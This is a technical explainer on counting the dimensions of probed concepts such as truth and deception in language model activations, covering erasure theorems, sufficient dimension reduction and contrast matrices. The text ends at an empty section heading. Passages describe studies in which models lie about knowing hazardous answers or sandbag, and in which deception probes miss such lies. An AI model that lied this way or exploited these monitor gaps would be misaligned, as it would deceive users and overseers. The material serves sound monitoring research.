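# Deciding how many dimensions a probed safety feature occupies

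## What it means for a concept to occupy one dimension or several

Probing is a technique from interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. Researchers feed a language model many labelled texts, record its internal state on each one, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from that state alone. In AI safety, the label is often whether a statement is true or whether the model is deceiving its user, because a probe that detected deception could be used to monitor the model with little extra compute. Papers that report such probes often also claim that the concept lies along one direction in the model's internal space, while others count two dimensions, or eight. Some of this disagreement is about the models, but much of it arises because "dimension" can refer to at least three different quantities.

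### Activations, probes and notation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The values at a given layer are called activations. Small models have several hundred activations per token and large models have thousands, so each text becomes a point in a space with that many coordinates.

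In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of sentences such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the closing punctuation mark. Subtracting the Chicago activations from the Toronto activations gives a paired difference that reflects both the gap between a true and a false sentence and the gap between Toronto and Chicago. Averaging over hundreds of pairs largely cancels the parts specific to each city, leaving truth and anything that accompanies truth in the data. In the city sentences, that includes the likelihood of the text, because truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text.

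The data contain n examples, each with an activation vector x of d coordinates and a label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The class-mean difference δ = μ₊ − μ₋ is the average activation of the true examples minus that of the false ones. The within-class covariance Σ is a d × d matrix that describes how activations scatter around the average of their own class. The data may also divide into K conditions, which are subsets whose examples share a topic, a wording, a polarity (affirmative or negated) or a type of lie. Each condition contains both labels, and δₖ is the class-mean difference inside condition k.

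A linear probe computes one number, w·x + b, and predicts "true" when that number is positive. The simplest choice of weights is w = δ, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses for concepts such as valid and invalid arguments. Linear discriminant analysis uses w = Σ⁻¹δ. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, arrives at this direction given unlimited data and equal scatter in both classes.

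The difference between the class means, δ, and the direction that best separates the classes, w, can point in quite different directions. Suppose δ = (1, 0), and both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. Then w points along Σ⁻¹δ, which is proportional to (1, −0.9). True and false examples do not differ, on average, in the second coordinate, yet the probe gives it nearly as much weight as the first, because subtracting it cancels noise that the two coordinates share. The angle between δ and w is about 42 degrees. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it out can be almost perpendicular, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

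### Three quantities that share a name

The discriminative dimension is the smallest number of linear coordinates that keep all the information the d-dimensional activations x hold about the label y. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some d × k matrix B makes y independent of x given Bᵀx. The idea comes from regression. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, ties it to R. A. Fisher's 1922 notion of a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses nothing relevant. Statisticians call the space that B spans the central subspace if a unique smallest one exists, which mild conditions guarantee, according to *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025).

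Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, restate the definition in terms of prediction error. Let Lₖ be the lowest error that any rule can reach using the first k coordinates of a suitable representation. As k grows, Lₖ falls or stays level, and the dimension is the smallest k beyond which Lₖ never falls. The rule can be nonlinear, but the coordinates must be linear, which can inflate the count. In an example from *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* (2014), the response depends only on the single quantity X₁ + X₂² + X₃³ + exp(X₄), but preserving that quantity takes four linear coordinates.

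The contrast dimension is the number of independent directions among δ₁, …, δ_K, which equals the rank of the matrix with them as rows. In Marks and Tegmark's plots for LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions. Opposite directions lie on one line, so they would give a contrast dimension of one. Statements about cities and their negations separated, at one layer, along roughly perpendicular axes, which would give a contrast dimension of two.

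The causal dimension is the number of directions through which changing the activations changes the model's relevant behaviour. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict version. For two prompts with activations x and x′, the test replaces the part of x along r chosen directions with the corresponding part of x′ and leaves the rest of x unchanged. If the model's answer always becomes the one it gives for x′, those r directions carry everything the answer depends on. The dimension is the smallest r for which this is true.

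A made-up model shows how far the three can diverge. It has three coordinates, each with some independent random noise, and half of the statements are negated. The averages are:

| Statement | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The class-mean difference is (2, 2, 0) for affirmative statements and (2, −2, 0) for negated ones, so the contrast dimension is two. The discriminative dimension is three because x₁ is noisy and the product of x₂ and x₃ gives a second noisy measure of truth, so the best classifier uses all three coordinates. If the later layers compute their answer from x₁ alone, the causal dimension is one. Without x₃, the contrast dimension is still two, but the discriminative dimension drops to one, since x₂ without the polarity is positive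 as often for true statements as for false ones. The pair x₁ and x₂ is a simplified version of the two-dimensional truth subspace that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in real models, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes as its starting point.

Different methods also give different dimension counts in real models. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent the correctness of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They tested probes on increasing numbers of components chosen using the labels, and separately searched for the number of directions at which swapping activations best flipped the predicted correctness. Probing and swapping peaked at three and five dimensions respectively for GPT-2, three and one for GPT-2 Large, and five and three for Mistral-7B. These peaks are not sharp. For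 example, GPT-2's probe had an AUC (or AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one) of 0.750, 0.758 and 0.753 with two, three and four components. The 0.008 gap between the first two is too small to settle whether the count is two or three. Even so, the two searches need not agree, because they optimise different things.

### The dimension of the whole cloud

The intrinsic dimension of the activations differs from all of these counts because it measures how many ways the points vary locally, without using labels. Cho and colleagues estimated it from the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. They found 20 to 55 dimensions in early layers and 8 to 12 at the layer where probes worked best. Topic, sentence length and grammar all contribute to these estimates.

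A low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low linear dimension, because the points may lie on a curve. A circle is intrinsically one-dimensional, since a single angle specifies any position on it, but it spans two linear dimensions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) argues that language models often encode features on curved surfaces.

The directions in which the activations vary most also need not involve the label. Principal component analysis finds those directions from the activations alone, and Cook reviews a long dispute over whether they should be expected to predict anything. In one of Cook's examples, chemists predicted the protein content of wheat from reflected light at six wavelengths. Two linear combinations of the measurements were enough, and they were most strongly related to the second, third and sixth principal components, even though the sixth has the least variance.

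### One two-dimensional feature, or two features

A feature that occupies two dimensions may or may not split into simpler parts. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts f₁ and f₂ that are either independent or never active together. Independent parts satisfy p(f₁, f₂) = p(f₁)p(f₂), as in their example of latitude and longitude. A feature whose parts are never active together is a mixture, like a code with a separate slot for each breed of dog. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either split.

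Days of the week pass this test. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found the seven days arranged in order around a circle. A point on a circle has the coordinates cos θ and sin θ, which are not independent, because if one is 1, the other must be 0. Neither coordinate stays at zero while the other varies. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because the circle looks much the same from every angle. Real activations never satisfy the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how closely each candidate meets it. They used the smallest mutual information between its parts over all rotations and the largest share of points that fall close to zero along some axis.

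"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" acknowledges that its definition of a multi-dimensional feature is purely statistical, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a model uses the feature. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use their circular representations of the days of the week to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 also has such a circle, but it got only 8 of 49 of these prompts right.

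Without noise, the four kinds of statement in the made-up model sit at the corners of a square in the plane of x₁ and x₂. When half the statements are negated, x₁ and x₂ are independent, so under the definition the plane splits into a general truth feature and a feature whose sign depends on polarity. The plane can also be split by rotating the axes 45 degrees. Affirmative statements fall on one diagonal and negated statements on the other, which makes the plane a mixture of "truth of affirmatives" and "truth of negations". If negated statements become rare, x₁ and x₂ are no longer independent, but the mixture remains. Either way, the plane holds two one-dimensional features, although its contrast dimension is two. A paper that finds two truth-related directions may therefore have found two concepts that both correlate with the label, and the conclusion can depend on the mix of statements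 in the dataset.

### What depends on the count

If lies differ from honest answers along several directions, a monitor that reads only one can miss some of them. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it. A standard deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, which means it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. Such a score does not show that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about truth probes. Al Zami and colleagues then built two directions without labelled lies. The persona direction contrasts deceptive role-play with honest role-play. The knowledge direction contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the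 same scripted denial. On lies about knowledge, the persona direction mostly tracked the wording of the reply. The knowledge direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth.

This is decent evidence that a probe can detect some kinds of deception and miss others, but weaker evidence that adding directions helps. On Llama, the sum of the two directions did no better across the benchmark than a persona direction alone. The choice of layer also mattered. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well, but it still flagged none of them at the benchmark's strict threshold.

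A single direction can also mix truth with related concepts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published linear probes on data that separated truth from likelihood, from the beliefs of a role-played persona, and from compliance with instructions. Every probe failed at least one of these tests. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 evaluation of lie detectors, reports that even after heavy optimisation, the best single-layer detector that did not rely on written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, and suggests using more of the activation space.

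Yu and colleagues note that too few dimensions miss signal and far too many accumulate noise. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2's probe fell from 0.758 with three components to 0.621 with thirty-two. In deception detection, extra directions may also carry the topic of the training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-play scenarios and tested them in other domains. Each probe read a single direction, which could lie anywhere in the activation space, and it scored 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Restricting that direction to the space spanned by about 15 well-chosen principal components raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.83. Yoo and Skapars picked those components using labelled examples from the test domains, so the scores are a ceiling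 that a monitor could not count on reaching. Probes restricted to the same number of components, chosen by variance alone, scored far lower on both tasks, so the gain did not come simply from using fewer dimensions.

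## Why a yes/no label tends to return a single direction

A yes/no label sorts the activations into two groups. Some standard methods then compare only the averages of the two groups, and others reduce each activation vector to one number. Either way, the method can return at most one direction, however many dimensions the feature occupies in the model.

### Two groups, one difference

Two averages differ by a single vector, δ, however many coordinates the activations have. A label with C values has C averages and up to C − 1 independent differences among them. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name for removing a concept from activations. In its experiments, removing part of speech, a label with 18 values, from the language model BERT took out 17 dimensions. The same method takes out one dimension for a yes/no label.

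A linear probe trained on a yes/no label finds a single direction because its output depends on the activation x only through w·x, where w is the probe's weight vector. Changing x perpendicular to w has no effect on the output. A probe with 99% accuracy has a better w than one with 60% accuracy, but both read one direction. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), notes that for a binary attribute each trained classifier is a single vector.

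Sliced inverse regression looks more promising, since statisticians designed it to find several directions at once. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, lay out the steps. The method first standardises the activations, so that they have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. It then slices the data by label, averages each slice, and finds the principal components of the slice averages. With two slices that hold shares ρ₁ and ρ₀ of the data and have averages m₁ and m₀, the matrix to decompose is

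V = ρ₁m₁m₁ᵀ + ρ₀m₀m₀ᵀ.

The overall mean is zero, so ρ₁m₁ + ρ₀m₀ = 0, and m₁ and m₀ lie on one line through the origin. Substituting gives V = ρ₁ρ₀(m₁ − m₀)(m₁ − m₀)ᵀ, which has rank one. In the original coordinates, its only direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that linear discriminant analysis returns. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification*, point out this limit and warn that it can make classification less accurate.

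Turning a graded quantity into a yes/no label can also discard directions. Ghojogh and colleagues cite a result that splitting a response at a threshold can shrink the central subspace but never enlarges it. If annotators score answers from 0 to 10 for deceptiveness and a researcher cuts the scale at 5, any direction that only distinguishes mild from severe deception among answers above 5 is not counted.

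### Why one erasure always works

Erasure experiments appear to test the claim more directly. A researcher removes one direction from the activations and trains a new probe on what is left. Even if the new probe does no better than guessing, the model may still store the concept along more than one direction.

A theorem in *LEACE* rules out this inference. Activations are "linearly guarded" if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + w·x has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss used to train most probes. The theorem is that activations are linearly guarded exactly when the class means are equal.

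The first half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. For each class, a linear predictor's average loss is therefore at least its loss at the class mean. If the two class means are equal, the predictor gives the same output at both, and a constant predictor with that output does at least as well. The second half uses the logistic loss and starts from the constant predictor that assigns "true" probability p, where p is the share of true examples. This predictor has weights w = 0, and the gradient of its expected loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)δ, where δ is the mean of the true examples minus the mean of the false ones. Unless δ is zero, moving w a small step along δ lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

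One projection makes the two class means equal. Let δ be the difference between the means and u = δ/‖δ‖, and replace each activation x with x − (x·u)u. The new difference is δ − (δ·u)u = 0, so the edited activations are linearly guarded.

This derivation holds for any data, including pixel values and activations with randomly shuffled labels. Removing one direction therefore removes all the linear information about a yes/no label in every dataset, so finding this in a model's activations is not evidence about how the model represents the concept.

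The guarantee covers only the examples used to compute δ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small difference between the means remains on new examples, and that its squared size scales with d/n when the signal is strong. So if a held-out probe drops to chance after the erasure, this mainly shows that n was large enough.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tried this projection on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. One projection along the mean difference removed the linear information about gender, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. A nonlinear classifier could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy, so the embeddings held information about gender outside that single direction.

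The erasure has to target δ rather than the direction of an accurate probe. In the earlier example with correlated noise, δ was (1, 0) and the best probe weights were proportional to (1, −0.9). With equally common Gaussian classes, that probe is 87% accurate. Projecting out its direction leaves part of δ, so a new probe still reaches 60%. Projecting out δ itself reduces a new probe's accuracy to 50%. INLP removes probe directions, which is one reason it needs several rounds. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) shows that the number of rounds can change with the coordinate system alone. The research group EleutherAI gives a separate argument for δ. If the labels match the model's own concept only imperfectly, interventions along δ are the best choice in the worst case. This is a reason to prefer δ over other single directions, but it isn't evidence about how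 many directions there are.

### An example with two informative coordinates

Suppose that true and false statements are equally common, that true ones have mean (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), and that each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 84% |
| x₂ alone | 84% |
| x₁ + x₂ | 92% |
| Anything left after removing the mean difference | 50% |

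A probe that predicts "true" when x₁ is above zero classifies a true statement correctly if the noise exceeds −1, which has probability 0.84. A probe that uses x₁ + x₂ instead is correct with probability 0.92, because the sum has means of 2 and −2 and a standard deviation of √2. The difference between the class means is (2, 2). Removing that direction leaves only x₁ − x₂, which has mean 0 and variance 2 in both classes.

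Both coordinates were informative, and one erasure removed the label information from both. The discriminative dimension is one here, since x₁ + x₂ keeps everything the activations hold about the label, but the erasure would have given the same result if the dimension had been larger. For example, the earlier made-up model of affirmative and negated statements has a discriminative dimension of three and a contrast dimension of two. Averaged over both polarities, its true statements have mean (1, 0, 0) and its false ones (−1, 0, 0), so removing x₁ is enough to stop every linear predictor from beating a constant.

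### Conditions that cancel

Pooling affirmative and negated statements can hide a label completely, as happens with the two remaining coordinates in that model. Coordinate x₃ is the polarity (+1 or −1), and x₂ is truth with its sign reversed for negated statements. If the noise is tiny, x₂ separates true from false perfectly within each polarity. But the class-mean differences in (x₂, x₃) are (2, 0) for affirmative statements and (−2, 0) for negated ones, so they average to zero when there are equal numbers of each. A probe trained with logistic loss on the pooled data then gets zero weights, and sliced inverse regression returns no direction.

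The pooled difference also depends on the make-up of the dataset. He and colleagues use the law of total covariance to split it into parts. For two conditions A and B with shares π_A and π_B of the data, fractions ρ_A and ρ_B of true statements, and average activations m_A and m_B, their formula becomes

p(1 − p)δ = π_A ρ_A(1 − ρ_A)δ_A + π_B ρ_B(1 − ρ_B)δ_B + π_A π_B(ρ_A − ρ_B)(m_A − m_B).

If truth is equally common in both conditions, the last term is zero and δ is the weighted average π_A δ_A + π_B δ_B. In the example, a dataset with three affirmative statements for every negated one would have a pooled difference of (1, 0) instead of zero, even though the model is the same. If truth is more common in one condition, the last term adds a component unrelated to truth. For example, if 80% of the statements about cities are true and 20% of those about animals are true, the pooled direction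 points partly from animals to cities.

### The exchange on LessWrong

This issue came up in the comments on the LessWrong post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, which examined contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a truth probe without labels by requiring its probabilities for "yes" and "no" answers to the same question to sum to about one. The post's author trained a CCS probe, then a second one perpendicular to the first, and so on for 20 rounds. Accuracy barely fell, going from 92% to 91% on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, with the first direction removed. When the author instead projected out the difference between the class means, both CCS and supervised probes dropped to about 50%. The author concluded that a single direction contains all the linearly available information about truth.

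One of the creators of CCS took this as a sign that there is "just functionally one truth-like feature/direction". Another commenter objected that the result might be "more a fact about linear algebra rather than a fact about LLMs". To illustrate the objection, the commenter generated artificial data in which two coordinates each predicted the label but had different distributions. After the commenter projected out the mean difference, a linear classifier could no longer predict the label, just as with the real activations.

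The objection is correct about the erasure, but the 20 perpendicular probes do not show that there are 20 features either. In the post's example, all true points sit at (1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, …, −1), so every coordinate is a perfect classifier even though all the information lies along the diagonal. The creator of CCS suspected something similar, since many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space.

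Another commenter generalized the algebra. Let Σₓ be the covariance of all the activations, and suppose some feature equals v·x + c. Removing the direction Σₓv leaves only readings w·x with w perpendicular to Σₓv, and the covariance of any such reading with the feature is wᵀΣₓv = 0. If the feature is the least-squares fit to a yes/no label, Σₓv is proportional to δ, so removing it is the same as the mean projection. If the activations as a whole are Gaussian, uncorrelated readings are also independent, so the erasure removes all information about anything computed from v·x, including what a nonlinear probe could find.

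### Accuracy, ranking and outliers

The post's author agreed that the effect is not specific to neural networks, but replied that it does not always hold either. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had drawn examples in which classes with equal means remain easy to tell apart, because a few outliers pull one mean away from the bulk of its class.

A small example shows how this fits with the theorem. Put 99 true examples at +1, one true example at −99, and 100 false examples at 0. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant on any convex loss. Yet the rule "true if x is above 0.5" is right on 199 of the 200 examples. The theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy is not convex. Accuracy counts the example at −99 as a single mistake, while logistic loss grows with how far off the prediction is. The same effect can occur without outliers, as in the cancelling example, where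 the rule "true if x₂ + x₃ is above 1" correctly classifies three of the four kinds of statement.

The same gap affects AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks the examples. He and colleagues note that some linear scores can still be informative when the class means are equal. In the outlier case, x itself has an AUROC of 0.99. A probe fitted with logistic loss would miss this because it outputs a constant on its training data, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. That 0.5 follows from the theorem, so reporting it adds no new evidence.

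Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a central point chosen to maximize the smallest number of examples in any half-space containing it. Projecting along the line between the two medians guarantees that any linear classifier makes at least a certain number of mistakes, and they prove that no single projection can guarantee substantially more in the worst case. The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With n examples per class and d coordinates, it is about n/(d + 1) mistakes, or three for 10,000 examples per class and 4,096 coordinates. Exact Tukey medians also take a lot of computation in high dimensions, so their experiments used only the means. One erasure therefore does not always suffice in principle to remove a linear classifier's accuracy, although the mean projection worked well on their embeddings.

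### What survives within subgroups

Erasing the label from the pooled data can also leave it readable within each condition. If the made-up model has unit noise, a linear probe trained only on affirmative statements is 92% accurate. Removing x₁ lowers this to 84%, while a linear probe trained on all the statements together falls to chance.

He and colleagues found this pattern in image models. They used 19,237 chest X-rays and tried to erase one attribute, the presence of a chest tube, from vectors that summarise each image. Chest tubes are closely tied to a collapsed lung, which appeared in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube. After the erasure, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. The erasure had seemed to work when all images were tested together, because an attacker who saw only the edited vectors predicted the presence of a tube less accurately than someone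 who knew only the diagnosis. They also tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in all four the erased attribute was still detectable within subgroups. The gap between the results for all images together and those within subgroups grew as the two attributes became more strongly associated.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a comparable check on text, including biographies labelled with gender and profession. Most erasure methods satisfied the linear criterion on the biographies, but separate probes within each task class still detected the concept.

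Information that survives within subgroups does not necessarily mean the concept has several dimensions. Suppose truth is more common in one topic than in another. After the erasure, the left side of the covariance formula is zero. If the topics still have different average activations, the last term on the right is not zero, so the other two terms cannot both be zero. Truth must therefore remain linearly readable in at least one topic.

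Balancing the data removes the problem. If every condition has the same share of true statements, and all the δₖ lie along one line without cancelling, then the pooled δ lies along that line too, and removing it removes the label from every condition. If the label survives in some condition, that indicates, apart from sampling error, either a contrast dimension of at least two or conditions that cancel exactly. Unlike the pooled test, this one can fail, so its result is evidence about the model.

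He and colleagues also built an eraser that clears each subgroup separately. The number of directions it removes equals the dimension of the space spanned by the within-subgroup covariances. Each covariance is proportional to the corresponding δₖ, so this number is the contrast dimension, which is at most two for two subgroups.

### When one direction really is enough

A single direction is enough in the standard case where the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and the two classes have the same covariance Σ. The terms −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x and +½xᵀΣ⁻¹x cancel in the log ratio of the class densities, leaving δᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, where δ is the difference between the class means. The probability that a statement is true therefore depends on the activation x only through its projection onto Σ⁻¹δ. Chen and colleagues prove that their method, which does not slice the data and could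 return more directions, returns only this one in this case.

These assumptions can be tested with a nonlinear probe. If they hold, removing δ leaves the two classes with the same mean and covariance. Gaussian distributions that share both are identical, so the nonlinear probe should fail too. The word embeddings of Haghighatkhah and colleagues did not satisfy the assumptions, since the nonlinear classifier reached 81.6% accuracy. Data that mix several conditions are also unlikely to satisfy them, because a mixture of clusters is generally not Gaussian.

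If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the log ratio includes ½xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x, where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariances of the true and false classes. The discriminative dimension can then be anything up to d.

### What second-order methods can add

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) looks for such differences. As *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) puts the contrast, sliced inverse regression works from the conditional mean of the data given the label, and SAVE from the conditional variance. After standardising the activations, it computes the covariance Vₛ within each slice s and finds the leading eigenvectors of

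M = Σₛ ρₛ(I − Vₛ)².

SAVE can return more than one direction from a binary label because I − Vₛ can have any rank even with two slices, although Chen and colleagues list it among the methods restricted to one. When the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, SAVE does return one direction, the same one as linear discriminant analysis. In the cancelling example it returns two. Without noise, x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of +1 among true statements and −1 among false ones, so I − Vₛ has zeros on the diagonal and −1 or +1 off it. Its square is the identity matrix in both cases, so M has two eigenvalues of 1. *Bayesian inverse regression for dimension reduction with small datasets* (2019) describes this advantage more generally, saying that SAVE can recover information that sliced inverse regression misses because of symmetry.

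One of the two directions in that example is x₃, the polarity. A classifier needs it to interpret x₂, but few researchers would call it a second truth direction. SAVE would also respond if the true statements in a dataset covered a wider range of topics than the false ones, since that changes the covariance too.

Ghojogh and colleagues describe SAVE as exhaustive, meaning it can recover the whole central subspace, whereas sliced inverse regression may recover only part of it. This result requires assumptions that hold for Gaussian data but may not hold for activations. Sample size is a bigger obstacle. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 3,000 true and 3,000 false examples, each Vₛ is zero in at least 1,097 directions, and SAVE would treat all of them as informative even if the labels were random. Dividing the data into conditions and computing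 one mean difference for each is a way to look beyond the first direction with less data, because means take far fewer examples to estimate than covariances.

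## Choosing which matrix to decompose

The mean differences from K conditions form the rows of a contrast matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the rows extend along it. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Researchers can also apply SVD to the raw activations, the individual paired differences, or the weight vectors of several probes, but the rank measures something different in each case.

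| Matrix | One row per | What the rank counts, without noise | Highest rank | What else enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, minus their mean | text | directions in which the texts differ for any reason | number of texts − 1 | topic, wording, length, last token |
| Paired differences | pair | directions in which the two members of a pair differ | number of pairs | the swapped words, and any other difference within pairs |
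| Contrast matrix | condition | the contrast dimension | number of conditions | features that accompany the label within a condition |
| Probe weights | probe | independent directions that probes read | number of probes | the covariance of the noise, and the training method |

None of these ranks can exceed d, the number of coordinates. Sampling noise gives almost any measured matrix its highest possible rank, so in practice we count the singular values larger than noise would produce.

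### Raw activations

The label appears among the first principal components of raw activations only if little else varies. Marks and Tegmark limited other variation by giving each dataset a single topic and sentence template. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, true and false statements then separated in the top two components. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

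The first component can also be a poor guide to the concept. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) tried to change Llama-7B-Chat's answers by adding a vector to its activations. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, adding the average paired difference produced the target answer on 90% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 62% for the first component of the raw activations.

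### Paired differences

Subtracting the activations of one text in a pair from those of the other removes whatever the two texts share, including their topic. Francesco Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". If truth shifted every activation by the same vector v, every row of the paired-difference matrix D would equal v, so D would have rank one.

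Standard PCA first subtracts the mean row, which would destroy this signal. Im and Li point out that if all the differences equal v, nothing varies and there is no first component. Centring can also damage the contrast matrix. In the earlier made-up model of affirmative and negated statements, the contrast matrix has rows (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0). Subtracting their mean leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), so the rank drops from two to one and the general truth direction disappears. Both matrices should therefore stay uncentred.

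Real pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the label. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) decomposed the paired differences in Llama-2-7B's activations on COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. They first discounted directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway. The leading direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and it predicted the correct answer only 53% of the time. The next direction predicted it 70% of the time. Counting both directions as dimensions of truth would wrongly include sentiment.

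### Why swapping labels leaves the spectrum unchanged

Sentiment can dominate D even though it points towards the correct answer only about half the time, because the spectrum of D does not depend on which member of each pair is true. Vicidomini states this as Lemma 1. Let dᵢ be the activation of the true text in pair i minus that of the false one. Swapping the labels of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, so any set of swaps multiplies each row by a sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1. The squared singular values of D are the eigenvalues of DᵀD, and after the swaps

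DᵀD = Σᵢ (sᵢdᵢ)(sᵢdᵢ)ᵀ = Σᵢ sᵢ²dᵢdᵢᵀ = Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ,

because sᵢ² = 1. The singular values stay the same, and so do the directions in activation space that go with them.

For Vicidomini, this is an advantage because the method can find a truth axis, up to its sign, without knowing which sentences are true. It is a drawback for counting dimensions because researchers often build a null spectrum by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis, and here every shuffle gives exactly the observed spectrum. Centring D doesn't solve this, because it removes the average difference, which is large for the real labels and close to zero after random swaps. The shuffled data therefore usually have more variance left than the real data.

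Shuffling the labels does work for held-out accuracy, because the labels still determine which end of the axis counts as true and how to score the test pairs. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini's axis reached an AUC of 0.938, while 200 rounds of random swaps averaged 0.588, which is above 0.5 because each round selected its best layer. This is good evidence that the axis carries information about truth, but it doesn't show how many other directions do.

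Shuffling also works for condition averages. Take two pairs with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Swapping the second pair leaves the singular values of D at √18 and √2 but changes the average difference from (3, 0) to (0, 1). With many pairs, random swaps make the differences largely cancel, and the remaining averages give a null spectrum for the contrast matrix. The swaps must be independent from pair to pair, because swapping a whole condition at once only reverses the sign of one row of the contrast matrix, which again leaves its spectrum unchanged. Other null procedures can alter the spectrum of D itself. One example is flipping the sign of each entry separately, as in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020).

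### What the contrast matrix isolates

Suppose there are K conditions with n pairs each, so that D has N = nK rows. In a large sample,

DᵀD/N ≈ (1/K) Σₖ δₖδₖᵀ + S,

where δₖ is the mean difference in condition k and S is the average covariance of the paired differences within conditions. The rank of the first term is the contrast dimension. S contains everything that varies from pair to pair, such as sentiment in COPA or the identity of the swapped words, and it can have far higher rank. If M is the measured contrast matrix, the expected value of MᵀM/K is the same expression with S/n in place of S. Averaging 60 pairs per condition therefore shrinks the unwanted term sixtyfold and leaves the first term intact. This is why the contrast matrix gives the most direct answer to how many directions the label occupies across conditions.

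Averaging still leaves in any feature that accompanies the label throughout a condition, such as sentence length if the true statements are always longer.

The rank cannot exceed K, because K vectors span at most K dimensions, so a study with two conditions can find at most two. Adding conditions raises this limit, but it helps only if the new conditions vary something that changes the feature's direction. Vicidomini fitted separate truth axes for 33 categories of fact, such as a person's native language or the continent a place belongs to. The pairs in every category were affirmative, so the 33 axes could not reveal a direction that appears only when statements are negated.

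A contrast matrix also limits the influence of any single condition, because each condition gets one row however many pairs it has. An earlier version of the experiment pooled the pairs from eight categories, and the leading direction of D in a Qwen model had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis of the continent category alone. Conditions with larger mean differences still count for more in a contrast matrix. Scaling all rows to the same length removes that imbalance, but it magnifies the noise in conditions where the label has little effect.

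### Stacked probe weights

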